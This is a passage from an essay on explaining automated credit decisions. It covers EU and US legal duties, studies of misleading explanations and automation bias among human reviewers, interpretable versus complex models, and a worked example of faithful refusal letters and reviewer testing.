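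The Australian rule was simple, so the description was faithful. A simplified account of a credit model with forty inputs may be right for most applicants but wrong for the one who receives it. Vredenburgh's argument is most convincing for mistakes in the rule itself, and less convincing for a mistake about one person unless that person can also see their own data.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) doubt that informed self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. They agree that explanations must be reliable, meaning that they track the truth, and add that people must be able to verify them independently. But they argue that when a decision-maker has to discover the right criteria while making decisions, requiring such explanations would make the decisions less accurate. They accept that organisations sometimes still owe explanations that meet these requirements, for reasons of legality,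 fairness or trust.

A firm hiring a head of design, for example, may only realise what it wants after meeting several candidates. If it has to announce criteria that outsiders can check, it may judge candidates by years of experience instead and hire someone worse. The objection seems weaker for consumer loans, because the bank knows from the start that it wants to predict repayment. Even if Cordasco and Véliz are right, their argument limits how much explanation people are owed, and wouldn't justify a bank giving false reasons.

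*No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that no such right exists in most cases. Huang and Grote describe a common worry among critics of the right, that it holds algorithms to a higher standard than institutions have traditionally had to meet. They reply that alternatives such as independent safety testing would give the person affected no active part in correcting the decision.

### Can explanations discourage justified objections?

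An explanation can also make people less likely to object. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested how additional information affects people's opinion of an unfair model in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They used data on about 20,000 law graduates who had taken the American bar exam. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates passed, the model was right in 93.7 percent of cases, compared with 94.8 percent for predicting that everyone would pass.

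The researchers recruited participants online and split them into three groups. Everyone reviewed eight candidates and predicted whether each would pass. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about where the model came from. The second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it showed how the model worked.

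| What participants saw | Participants | Trust rating | Fairness across races (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, prediction and origin of the model | 28 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| The same, with accuracy statistics | 27 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| The same, with statistics, charts and similar candidates | 28 | 25.3 | 4.8 |

Participants in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. They had followed the model in 89.3 percent of their wrong judgments about candidates, compared with 75.3 percent in the other two groups. They also trusted the model significantly more than the first group did. Ratings of racial fairness differed significantly between the groups, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not.

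In the first group, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned problems with race or gender in their written comments, more than in either of the other groups. Eight said important information was missing, also the most of any group. Across all three groups, only three people showed even a partial understanding of what drove the predictions, and nobody described it completely.

The explanations contained no false statements, but they still misled people. They showed the candidates' grades and test scores, which suggested that the model had used them. They also showed the three similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted that every Black man would fail. A faithful explanation would have been that the model predicted failure because the candidate was a Black man.

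Correll and colleagues connect this with what earlier researchers called "placebic" or "empty" explanations, which contain nothing useful but persuade people by looking informative. Their experiment didn't include a useful explanation for comparison, so it can't show that all explanations have this effect, and the groups were small. More importantly, participants judged other people's cases, and nobody could object or appeal. A candidate the model had failed would have a much stronger reason to look for problems.

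### The charge that the right is a sedative

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that the legal right to an explanation could have this calming effect. Companies write the explanations, choose what to include and have an interest in avoiding complaints. They can withhold technical details, so neither the applicant nor an independent critic can easily check the explanations. He adds that companies can use the procedure for trade secrets to delay, because it relies on overworked authorities and courts.

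He also points to research on procedural justice, which finds that people can value a procedure even when it gives them no influence over the outcome. A considerate letter might therefore make an applicant feel better treated without making her any more able to reverse the decision. *An Uninterpretable Right* similarly calls rights to explanation a "reassuring but ultimately misleading" response to the difference between legal and machine reasoning.

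Metikoš exaggerates when he says that EU law provides "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation", because the Vienna judgment rules out a false description of the procedure. He is more convincing when he says that people have no assurance that an explanation is reliable. But he offers no data on whether people who receive explanations complain less, and the bar exam experiment provides none either.

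The best argument for explanations is that even a short or imperfect one can expose wrong data. An applicant who has never missed a payment, for example, can spot the error if the reason given for refusing credit is "delinquent credit obligations". Metikoš still wants to keep the right to an explanation. He hopes courts will read the AI Act as requiring models that people can reliably explain and as giving outside critics more access.

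Whether an explanation helps someone challenge a bank's decision depends on which reasons the bank gives. If a bank refuses an applicant because of another customer's missed payments, a letter that mentions those payments will probably lead her to complain. A letter that advises her to earn 300 euros more won't, even if the higher income would have changed the decision. A letter that wrongly gives unstable employment as the reason may be worse than no explanation, because an applicant who gets no reason can still ask why she was refused.

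A low number of complaints doesn't prove that a bank's refusals are sound. An applicant who was wrongly refused but believes the bank's letter about her employment won't appear in the complaint figures, and neither will an applicant who was correctly refused. To tell them apart, someone would have to check the files of people who never complained.

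## Does mandatory human review prevent over-reliance?

A reviewer could catch mistakes that the people affected never complain about. European law requires human involvement both after the decision and while the system is in use.

The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies after an automated decision has been made, and nobody has to review the case unless the person affected asks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of this right.

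The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply whether or not anyone complains. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that overseers can understand the output and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't start until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

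Article 14 mentions automation bias but doesn't specify how to prevent it. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, wants the article turned into more practical guidance (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Compliance will also be hard to check because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, it is hard to establish that automation bias swayed a reviewer without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Accuracy figures aren't enough, since overseers are also meant to protect fundamental rights under Article 14. In hiring, for example, an overseer would have to apply EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and not just the provider's statistical measure of fairness.

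### What makes a review more than a formality

European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An employee who approves every score therefore doesn't take the decision outside Article 22. In a 2025 draft, the Dutch authority added that reviewers need genuine power to overrule the system and must do so when a case calls for it. They also need enough information to depart from the system's recommendation, according to an article in the National Law Review.

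In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the largest fine for a lack of human review. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, confirms the amount. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

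The case began when 171 French drivers reported the practice to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to CNIL in 2020. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The fine was about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 percent.

Uber has appealed, so the findings may not stand. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

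Even if the courts uphold the fine, a bank will learn little from it about its own reviewers. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the authority didn't have to decide how carefully a reviewer must look. The case is more useful for understanding when review should happen. Uber says its policies let drivers dispute a suspension, but the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first. A driver who wins a dispute might get his account back, but he will already have lost income.

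### Professionals who saw the explanation

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a Joint Research Centre study, tested whether reviewers stop a system from discriminating. In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much money to return to a lender. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

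About a third of the professionals decided without help. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers used LIME to explain both models' grades, showing plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, so a man's profile could show two plus signs next to his gender. They warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

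The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those without a model favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The warning and the signs did not make people more wary of the generic model, which suggests that awareness of a bias is not enough to resist it.

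Yet the professionals didn't rely heavily on either model. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both descriptions fit the data, since the professionals earned less by ignoring good advice but still picked up some of the model's bias.

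Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest one reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment also rewarded them only for picking applicants who performed well. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Everyone who used a model also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show what effect the plus and minus signs had.

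Officials may also follow advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on public sector decisions, as evidence that people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. They draw a similar conclusion about their own participants, but their evidence for it is weak because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much without a model as with one. Someone who prefers men will agree more often with a model that recommends men, even if she ignores it.

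### Workers who knew more than the algorithm

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the models used only information that the professionals could also see. The professionals could weigh that information differently, but they had no extra facts to correct the models with. Child protection workers in the United States usually do have such facts, and the combination of human and algorithm worked much better there.

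*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in one American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly selected set of families, they could consult an algorithm that used past child welfare records to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It gave a score from 1 to 20. The teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

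Children in this group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall and didn't simply choose the children with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the latest report. The improvement came mainly from complicated cases, including some where the workers said they were unsure. A case study of credit lending by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, also describes human judgement as indispensable in ambiguous cases.

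The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't, so it shows directly that the algorithm helped the workers. It is less certain that the workers also improved on the algorithm, because the researchers could not legally or practically let it decide alone. They estimated how it would have performed and concluded that it would probably have done worse than workers who had the score. They think it helped that workers clearly understood what data the algorithm used. But they varied only access to the tool, so the trial can't show whether explaining each score would have helped further.

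Results from courts are less encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70 percent of the time but were no better than judges without it at predicting who would reoffend. The review also cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that in sentencing, a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Some judges did outperform an algorithm, but a law that requires review applies to all reviewers, not just the best ones. These findings concern recommendations and don't isolate the effect of explaining them.

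### Why counting overrides isn't enough

A regulator who suspects that a bank's review is a formality might ask how often reviewers overrule the model. A rate of zero over thousands of cases would be good evidence against the bank. A higher rate shows that reviewers use their authority, but not whether they were right to overrule the model.

Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applicants and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Four reviewers could produce these results:

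| Reviewer | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| Picks 68 cases at random | 3 | 65 | 6.8% | 112 |
| Finds most errors but is too generous | 30 | 38 | 6.8% | 58 |
| Finds most errors and is more selective | 30 | 10 | 4.0% | 30 |

The random and the generous reviewer have the same override rate, though one finds ten times as many errors as the other. Even the generous reviewer leaves more wrong decisions than there were before. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

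e × c > (1 − e) × m

where e is the share of refusals that are wrong, c is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer overturns, and m is the share of correct refusals that she overturns. With 5 percent of refusals wrong, c has to be more than 19 times m. The generous reviewer overturns 60 percent of the wrong refusals and 4 percent of the correct ones, which is only 15 times as many. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for review to pass this test.

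The test counts every mistake as equally bad, though there are good reasons to weigh them differently. The generous reviewer saves 30 people from a wrongful refusal but also approves 38 loans that the bank should not have made. If a wrongful refusal does at least a third more harm than a wrongful loan, her work is worthwhile. Wrongful refusals mainly harm the applicants, so the bank may weigh the two mistakes differently from a legislator.

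### Do review and explanation support each other?

The AI Act treats explanation and oversight as complementary, because a reviewer who can interpret an output should be better able to correct it. This is true if she can check the explanation against other information. For example, if the explanation cites three missed payments, she can look them up in the full credit record.

If a reviewer sees only the data that the model used, she can judge little beyond whether the model's reasons sound sensible. Most of them will, because a large debt or a short credit history is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. The explanation therefore mainly gives her reasons to confirm the decision. In laboratory experiments, people who saw explanations often accepted more advice but were not much better at judging it.

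The two plus signs beside "male" in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were easy to understand, and the researchers had told the professionals how the model used gender. Reviewers evidently also need a reason to act on a problem they recognise, and neither the professionals' pay nor their idea of their job gave them one.

A review that only confirms the automated decision can leave the applicant worse off than no review. Any mistake remains, and the bank can cite the employee's approval as evidence that somebody checked. The bank may also use that approval to deny that the decision was solely automated, and the applicant would have to find out how the employee reviewed the case to prove otherwise.

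### The case for keeping a reviewer

Human review is most likely to correct a mistake when the reviewer has information the model lacked. Article 22(3) allows for this by letting the person affected express her point of view as well as ask for a human. The applicant who moved because she had inherited a flat can tell the reviewer so, but an employee who confirms refusals before the letters go out would never hear of it. Review on request may therefore correct a larger share of the mistakes it examines than routine review does. However, it doesn't help people who don't ask for it, including those who believed a false explanation.

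Human review also matters for a reason unrelated to error rates. Rijo describes the purpose of Article 22 as keeping a human answerable for decisions that change people's lives. An employee who has to sign a refusal can be asked to justify it, and can admit a mistake and reverse it. The United Kingdom has given this accountability less weight. Since February 2026 it has allowed significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

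A bank can fairly hold an employee responsible for a decision only if she could have decided otherwise. If it gives her two minutes per case, shows her only the model's reasons and questions her whenever she approves a loan the model recommended refusing, she will confirm nearly every refusal. The bank can then blame her for its mistakes, even though it has left the decision to the model.

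## How can an organisation explain without encouraging over-reliance?

A bank whose reviewers confirm nearly every score could change its model, its explanations or the reviewers' job. A useful change would help the bank meet its legal duty to explain and make its explanations faithful, without making reviewers more likely to accept wrong scores. No single change is likely to do all of this, so the bank will probably need several.

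### Using an interpretable model

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. She thinks explaining complex models perpetuates bad practices. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and criticises most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model.

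An interpretable model makes it much easier for a bank to describe the procedure it actually applied, as the Court of Justice requires, because the bank doesn't need a second method that might misdescribe that procedure. But the bank still has to choose which reasons to put in the letter, and the CFPB's two comparison methods can give different main reasons even for a simple table of points.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on several credit datasets, where ensembles (combinations of many models) gained 3 to 5 points. A 4-point gain, from 0.75 to 0.79, means the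 model ranks 79 of every 100 such pairs correctly instead of 75. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2021 comparison in which two ensemble methods, XGBoost and random forests, consistently beat the other models.

The difference can be much larger. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026) tests models that predict which companies will default. Only 1.4 percent of the companies did. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters that a model classifies correctly. XGBoost scored 0.901, and logistic regression, the standard interpretable method, scored 0.551. A model that predicted no defaults would score 0.5.

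The explainable boosting machine is another interpretable model, besides logistic regression. It mainly adds up a separate curve for each input. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it had the same AUC as XGBoost (0.981) on data about card fraud, with logistic regression close behind at 0.979. On data about heart disease, it beat XGBoost by 0.898 to 0.851. Neither dataset is about lending. An interpretable model also needs inputs that people can name, and those in the fraud data are anonymised, so nobody could turn that model's curves into reasons for a customer.

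A bank can also combine the two approaches by adding a few complex effects to a logistic regression. One method takes these effects from decision trees. The combination of a short credit history and high credit use could then have its own visible weight in the model, but the bank would still have to decide whether to name one factor or both in the letter.

The results vary so much that a bank should compare the models on its own records. Many lenders may lose little by choosing an interpretable model, since logistic regression is still the standard in regulated consumer lending. If the gap in accuracy is large, it also matters to applicants, because a less accurate model leads the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid.

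An interpretable model doesn't necessarily make reviewers more careful. The 2025 survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often increased people's reliance on predictions, including wrong ones. A table of points is a set of rules, and a reviewer who follows its arithmetic from three missed payments to a refusal may feel she has checked the decision, even if someone else missed the payments.

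### Keeping a complex model and testing the letters

If a complex model is clearly more accurate, the bank can keep it and commit to an explanation method, reference group and grouping of data before scoring anyone. It then has to check that its letters are faithful to the model. Sovrano and colleagues distinguish methods that extract information from a model from methods that present the information to people. The bank can make mistakes at either stage, so it should recompute the attributions behind a sample of letters and compare the letters' wording with those attributions.

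The sample can be fairly small. If a share p of all letters were wrong, the chance of drawing n correct letters in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. A bank that checks 300 random letters and finds no errors can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent are wrong. If it sends 20,000 refusals a year, nearly 200 of them could still be wrong.

The bank should also check how much its reasons depend on chance in training. To test how robust SHAP explanations are, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models of credit card default with the same settings but different random seeds. Suppose a bank does this and finds that debt is the main reason for an applicant's score in 60 models and missed payments in the other 40. A letter that lists debt first can still be faithful, because it describes the model that scored her.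 But the bank should keep a record of the comparison, since disagreement among equally good models may also be grounds for reversing a refusal.

A fixed method and good records let an auditor repeat the bank's calculations and see whether it followed its own rules. They don't affect reliance unless the bank also changes what reviewers see.

### What legal experts thought of the explanations

A faithful attribution may still be useless to a customer. For *The explanation dialogues*, researchers contacted about thirty experts on law and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. Participants played a bank's internal legal consultant and judged explanations of refused loans. The model was a random forest trained on German credit data, with 81.5 percent accuracy.

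All the experts saw a SHAP chart of the whole model. They also saw two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart for that applicant, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They criticised the chart of the whole model most, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case.

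A small majority of those who saw the counterfactuals thought these explanations would help a customer contest the decision, but not check whether it was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy", since it told the customer how to improve her chances, but that it didn't help assess discrimination. The researchers could not say that any of the four methods complied with the GDPR.

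They recommend plain text combined with charts, information about both the model and the individual case, and a layered format that lets readers open more detail. These recommendations are sensible but are based on very few people. The researchers also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful. The study shows how to make an explanation easier to understand, but the same techniques would make a false one more convincing. Each expert judged one correct refusal and one mistaken refusal, and their answers hardly differed between the two. Their opinion of a format is therefore weak evidence of whether it would expose a mistake.

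### Separate texts from one record

Layered explanations let the bank keep the letter short without withholding the details. But an applicant, a reviewer and an auditor use explanations for different purposes, so they need different information as well as different amounts. Loredan (2026) points out in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that even complete technical transparency doesn't help people who don't know what to look for. She wants organisations to plan their explanations while they design the system, and bases this on the GDPR's principle of data protection by design.

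The bank should give the applicant the true reasons for the refusal and the data it used. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the model and an indication of how uncertain the score is. The auditor needs access to the model. This division fits European law, which requires a concise explanation for the person affected but lets authorities and courts demand much more.

Separate explanations for different readers could also make it easier to mislead people. A bank might tell an applicant that her debt decided the outcome, while its reviewer sees that her recent move did. To prevent this, the bank should generate every explanation from the same record and let the auditor compare them. The applicant's letter can omit minor factors, but every reason it gives must be in the record.

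Separating what the customer sees from what the reviewer sees may reduce over-reliance, because the bank can remove the customer's polished explanation from the reviewer's screen. It is less clear what should replace it. Explaining the system's uncertainty is one option, but this made no significant difference in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues.

### Justifying the decision instead of describing the model

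In two interviews for the legal-expert study, participants wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as explain it. Górski proposes making justification the legal standard. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from the reasons they later give for it. A judgment should set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, but nobody expects the judge to report her brain activity or passing thoughts. A judge who hears an expert witness also can't just write that the expert decided the case.

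Górski wants a bank to treat a credit score like expert evidence. The letter explaining its decision should give the applicant the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument she can dispute. He says that technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies with its duty but tells the customer nothing she can use. In earlier research that he cites, lawyers were unsure how to interpret passages that software had marked as important. He also warns that overall weights can confuse people. For example, income might carry half the weight in a model, while credit history decides a particular case.

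Public bodies already have a similar duty. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that an administrative decision must state all its factual and legal grounds, and that machine learning models are not designed to do this. For example, a benefits agency can't find the legal basis for a refusal in a list of attributions.

A bank can write a convincing justification that has little to do with the score. Suppose its lending policy limits debt payments to 40 percent of income, and it rejects an applicant whose payments are 45 percent. Its letter correctly cites the policy and her figures. But the bank's model doesn't apply the policy, and last month it approved 300 of the 1,000 applicants who were above the limit. It would have approved her too without the three missed payments in her file, which the letter doesn't mention. The letter is persuasive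 but unfaithful, and it would breach both Regulation B and the GDPR.

Górski doesn't fully solve this problem. He describes a justification as "persuasive", and suggests that a language model could write one from the facts of the case and the technical explanation. He accepts that the result might only seem convincing, so he wants to support it with logical rules that express experts' knowledge of how the system works. A bank would have to test those rules against the model too, because experts can be wrong about how a complex model works. Górski also says that when a decision had a separate rationale, courts accepted that COMPAS, a proprietary American tool that predicts reoffending, could not be explained. A justification can therefore make it easier to leave a tool unexplained.

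A higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's reasons turn out to be wrong, which suggests a similar test for the bank's justification. If the applicant proves that her debt payments are really 35 percent of her income, and the bank still refuses her because her score hasn't changed enough, the policy was not the real reason for the refusal. A bank should cite a rule as its reason only if it applies that rule consistently or an employee really decided on that basis, and it should be prepared to reconsider if the reason proves false.

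A justification is much safer when added to a faithful explanation than when given alone. If missed payments raised the score, the bank can report that and then explain that customers who miss payments default more often. The applicant learns what counted against her and can dispute the bank's reason for using it. According to the European guidelines that Górski cites, organisations should say why the data they use are relevant.

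### Changing the reviewer's job

None of these changes makes the reviewer form her own opinion. Cognitive forcing means designing the task so that people have to think before they accept advice. One version makes them decide before they see the advice. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this two-step procedure from a one-step procedure in which people see the advice immediately. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort from people.

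Having reviewers decide before they see the model's advice also gives the bank better evidence about how they use it. Suppose a reviewer works through 100 test files for which the bank knows the right answers, and her first decision differs from the model's advice in 40. The advice is right in 30 of these cases, and she switches to it in 24. It is wrong in the other 10, and she switches in 6. She has corrected 24 of her own mistakes and adopted 6 of the model's. If the bank recorded only her final decisions, it couldn't tell those 6 from mistakes she would have made without the model.

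The main drawback is the extra time. Five more minutes on each of 12,000 applications a year adds up to 1,000 hours, more than half of one employee's working year. The bank could save time by using the procedure only for scores near its limit, but a serious error in the data can push a score far from the limit, so the bank should also include a random sample of other refusals. It also has to watch for reviewers who enter "refuse" every time without looking, and for those who stick to their first decision when the model is right.

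Tim Miller advocates an "evaluative" approach, in which the system shows people the evidence for and against each option instead of arguing for one. The closest test is a small experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which arguments on both sides seemed to help people judge right and wrong answers. But that result is uncertain, and reading two arguments takes longer than reading one. Palta and colleagues found that arguments against right answers made people doubt them, so a language model required to always produce a counterargument could lead a reviewer to abandon a sound decision.

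For a loan, showing facts would be safer than generating arguments. The screen could list the applicant's missed payments and debts on one side, and steady income and years in the same job on the other. These facts are evidence about the applicant but don't explain the score, so the bank shouldn't copy them into the letter as if they did. If the reviewer bases her decision on them, the bank has to include her reasons in the letter. The note she makes with her first decision records those reasons.

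### Refusing to automate

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, would allow fully automated decisions only with interpretable models, and never when they rest on predictions that depend on people's own choices, such as whether someone will default on a car loan. This would rule out fully automated consumer lending even if the model were a simple table of points. He would rather use complex models to support human decision-makers, for example by prompting them to consider other factors or showing them how they and their colleagues decided similar cases.

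But an employee who decides alone doesn't always explain the decision faithfully. Górski's distinction also applies to people, since a loan officer might refuse someone on a hunch and then cite the applicant's debt. The bank can't test her explanation by changing one fact and rerunning the decision, as it can with a model. She also has to predict whether the applicant will repay, so Douglas's objection to predicting people's choices applies to her too. Showing her similar cases could even make her rely more on wrong advice, since explanations based on examples have often had that effect.

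A better rule is that a model should not decide any case in which the explanation fails the bank's tests. American credit law already comes close to requiring this of lenders that can't identify their principal reasons. Stricter tests would leave more cases for employees to decide. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, using another comparison group changed the leading reason for nearly a third of refused applicants. A bank that sent all such cases to employees would lose much of the benefit of automation. It would send far fewer if it justified one comparison group in advance and sent only the cases in which the letter didn't match the model.

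### How one bank could do it

Suppose the applicant's bank trains an interpretable model on its own records and gets an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for its current model. The bank switches because the difference is small and it will no longer need a separate method to reconstruct the score. It leaves out changes of address, whose use would be hard to defend under the Consumer Credit Directive. The new model gives the applicant a score of 0.58. Without the three missed payments that belong to another customer, it would give her 0.43, and she would get the loan.

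The reviewer first sees the application and the full credit record, but not the score. She enters a provisional decision and a short reason. The screen then shows her the score, how far it is from the limit, and the main factors for and against approval, each with a link to the original entry. It also warns her about conflicts in the data. In this case, the address recorded with the missed payments has never been the applicant's. If the reviewer notices this, the bank can correct the file and approve the loan.

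Suppose she overlooks it and confirms the refusal for the same reasons as the model. The bank fills in a standard letter from its record:

> We have refused your application. Our scoring model estimated your risk of default at 58 percent, and we lend only when the estimate is below 50 percent. An employee reviewed your application and confirmed the refusal. The main reasons were three missed payments between March and May 2025 and your debts of 14,000 euros. In our past data, customers with missed payments or high debts defaulted more often. We enclose the data we used. If any of it is wrong, or if we should know something else about your situation, please tell us. A different employee will then reconsider your application.

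The applicant can see at once that the missed payments aren't hers. If she had inherited a flat and no longer paid rent, the letter would also give her a reason to mention it. The bank puts any advice about qualifying for a future loan on a separate page, so that she doesn't mistake it for the reason she was refused. An American lender could list the reasons more briefly, but would have to add the other information Regulation B requires.

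For the regulator, the bank keeps the exact data, the model version, the score, the method for choosing the main reasons, both of the reviewer's decisions and the letter. It also keeps the comparison of the two models and the results of a check on 300 randomly chosen letters. An auditor can run the model on the stored data and on altered versions of that data.

Finally, the bank tests its reviewers by adding 200 old files with planted errors to their normal work and showing the model's main factors for a random half of the files. If the reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors without the factors and only 42 of 100 with them, the bank should remove the factors from the reviewers' screen. It can still send applicants the same letter.
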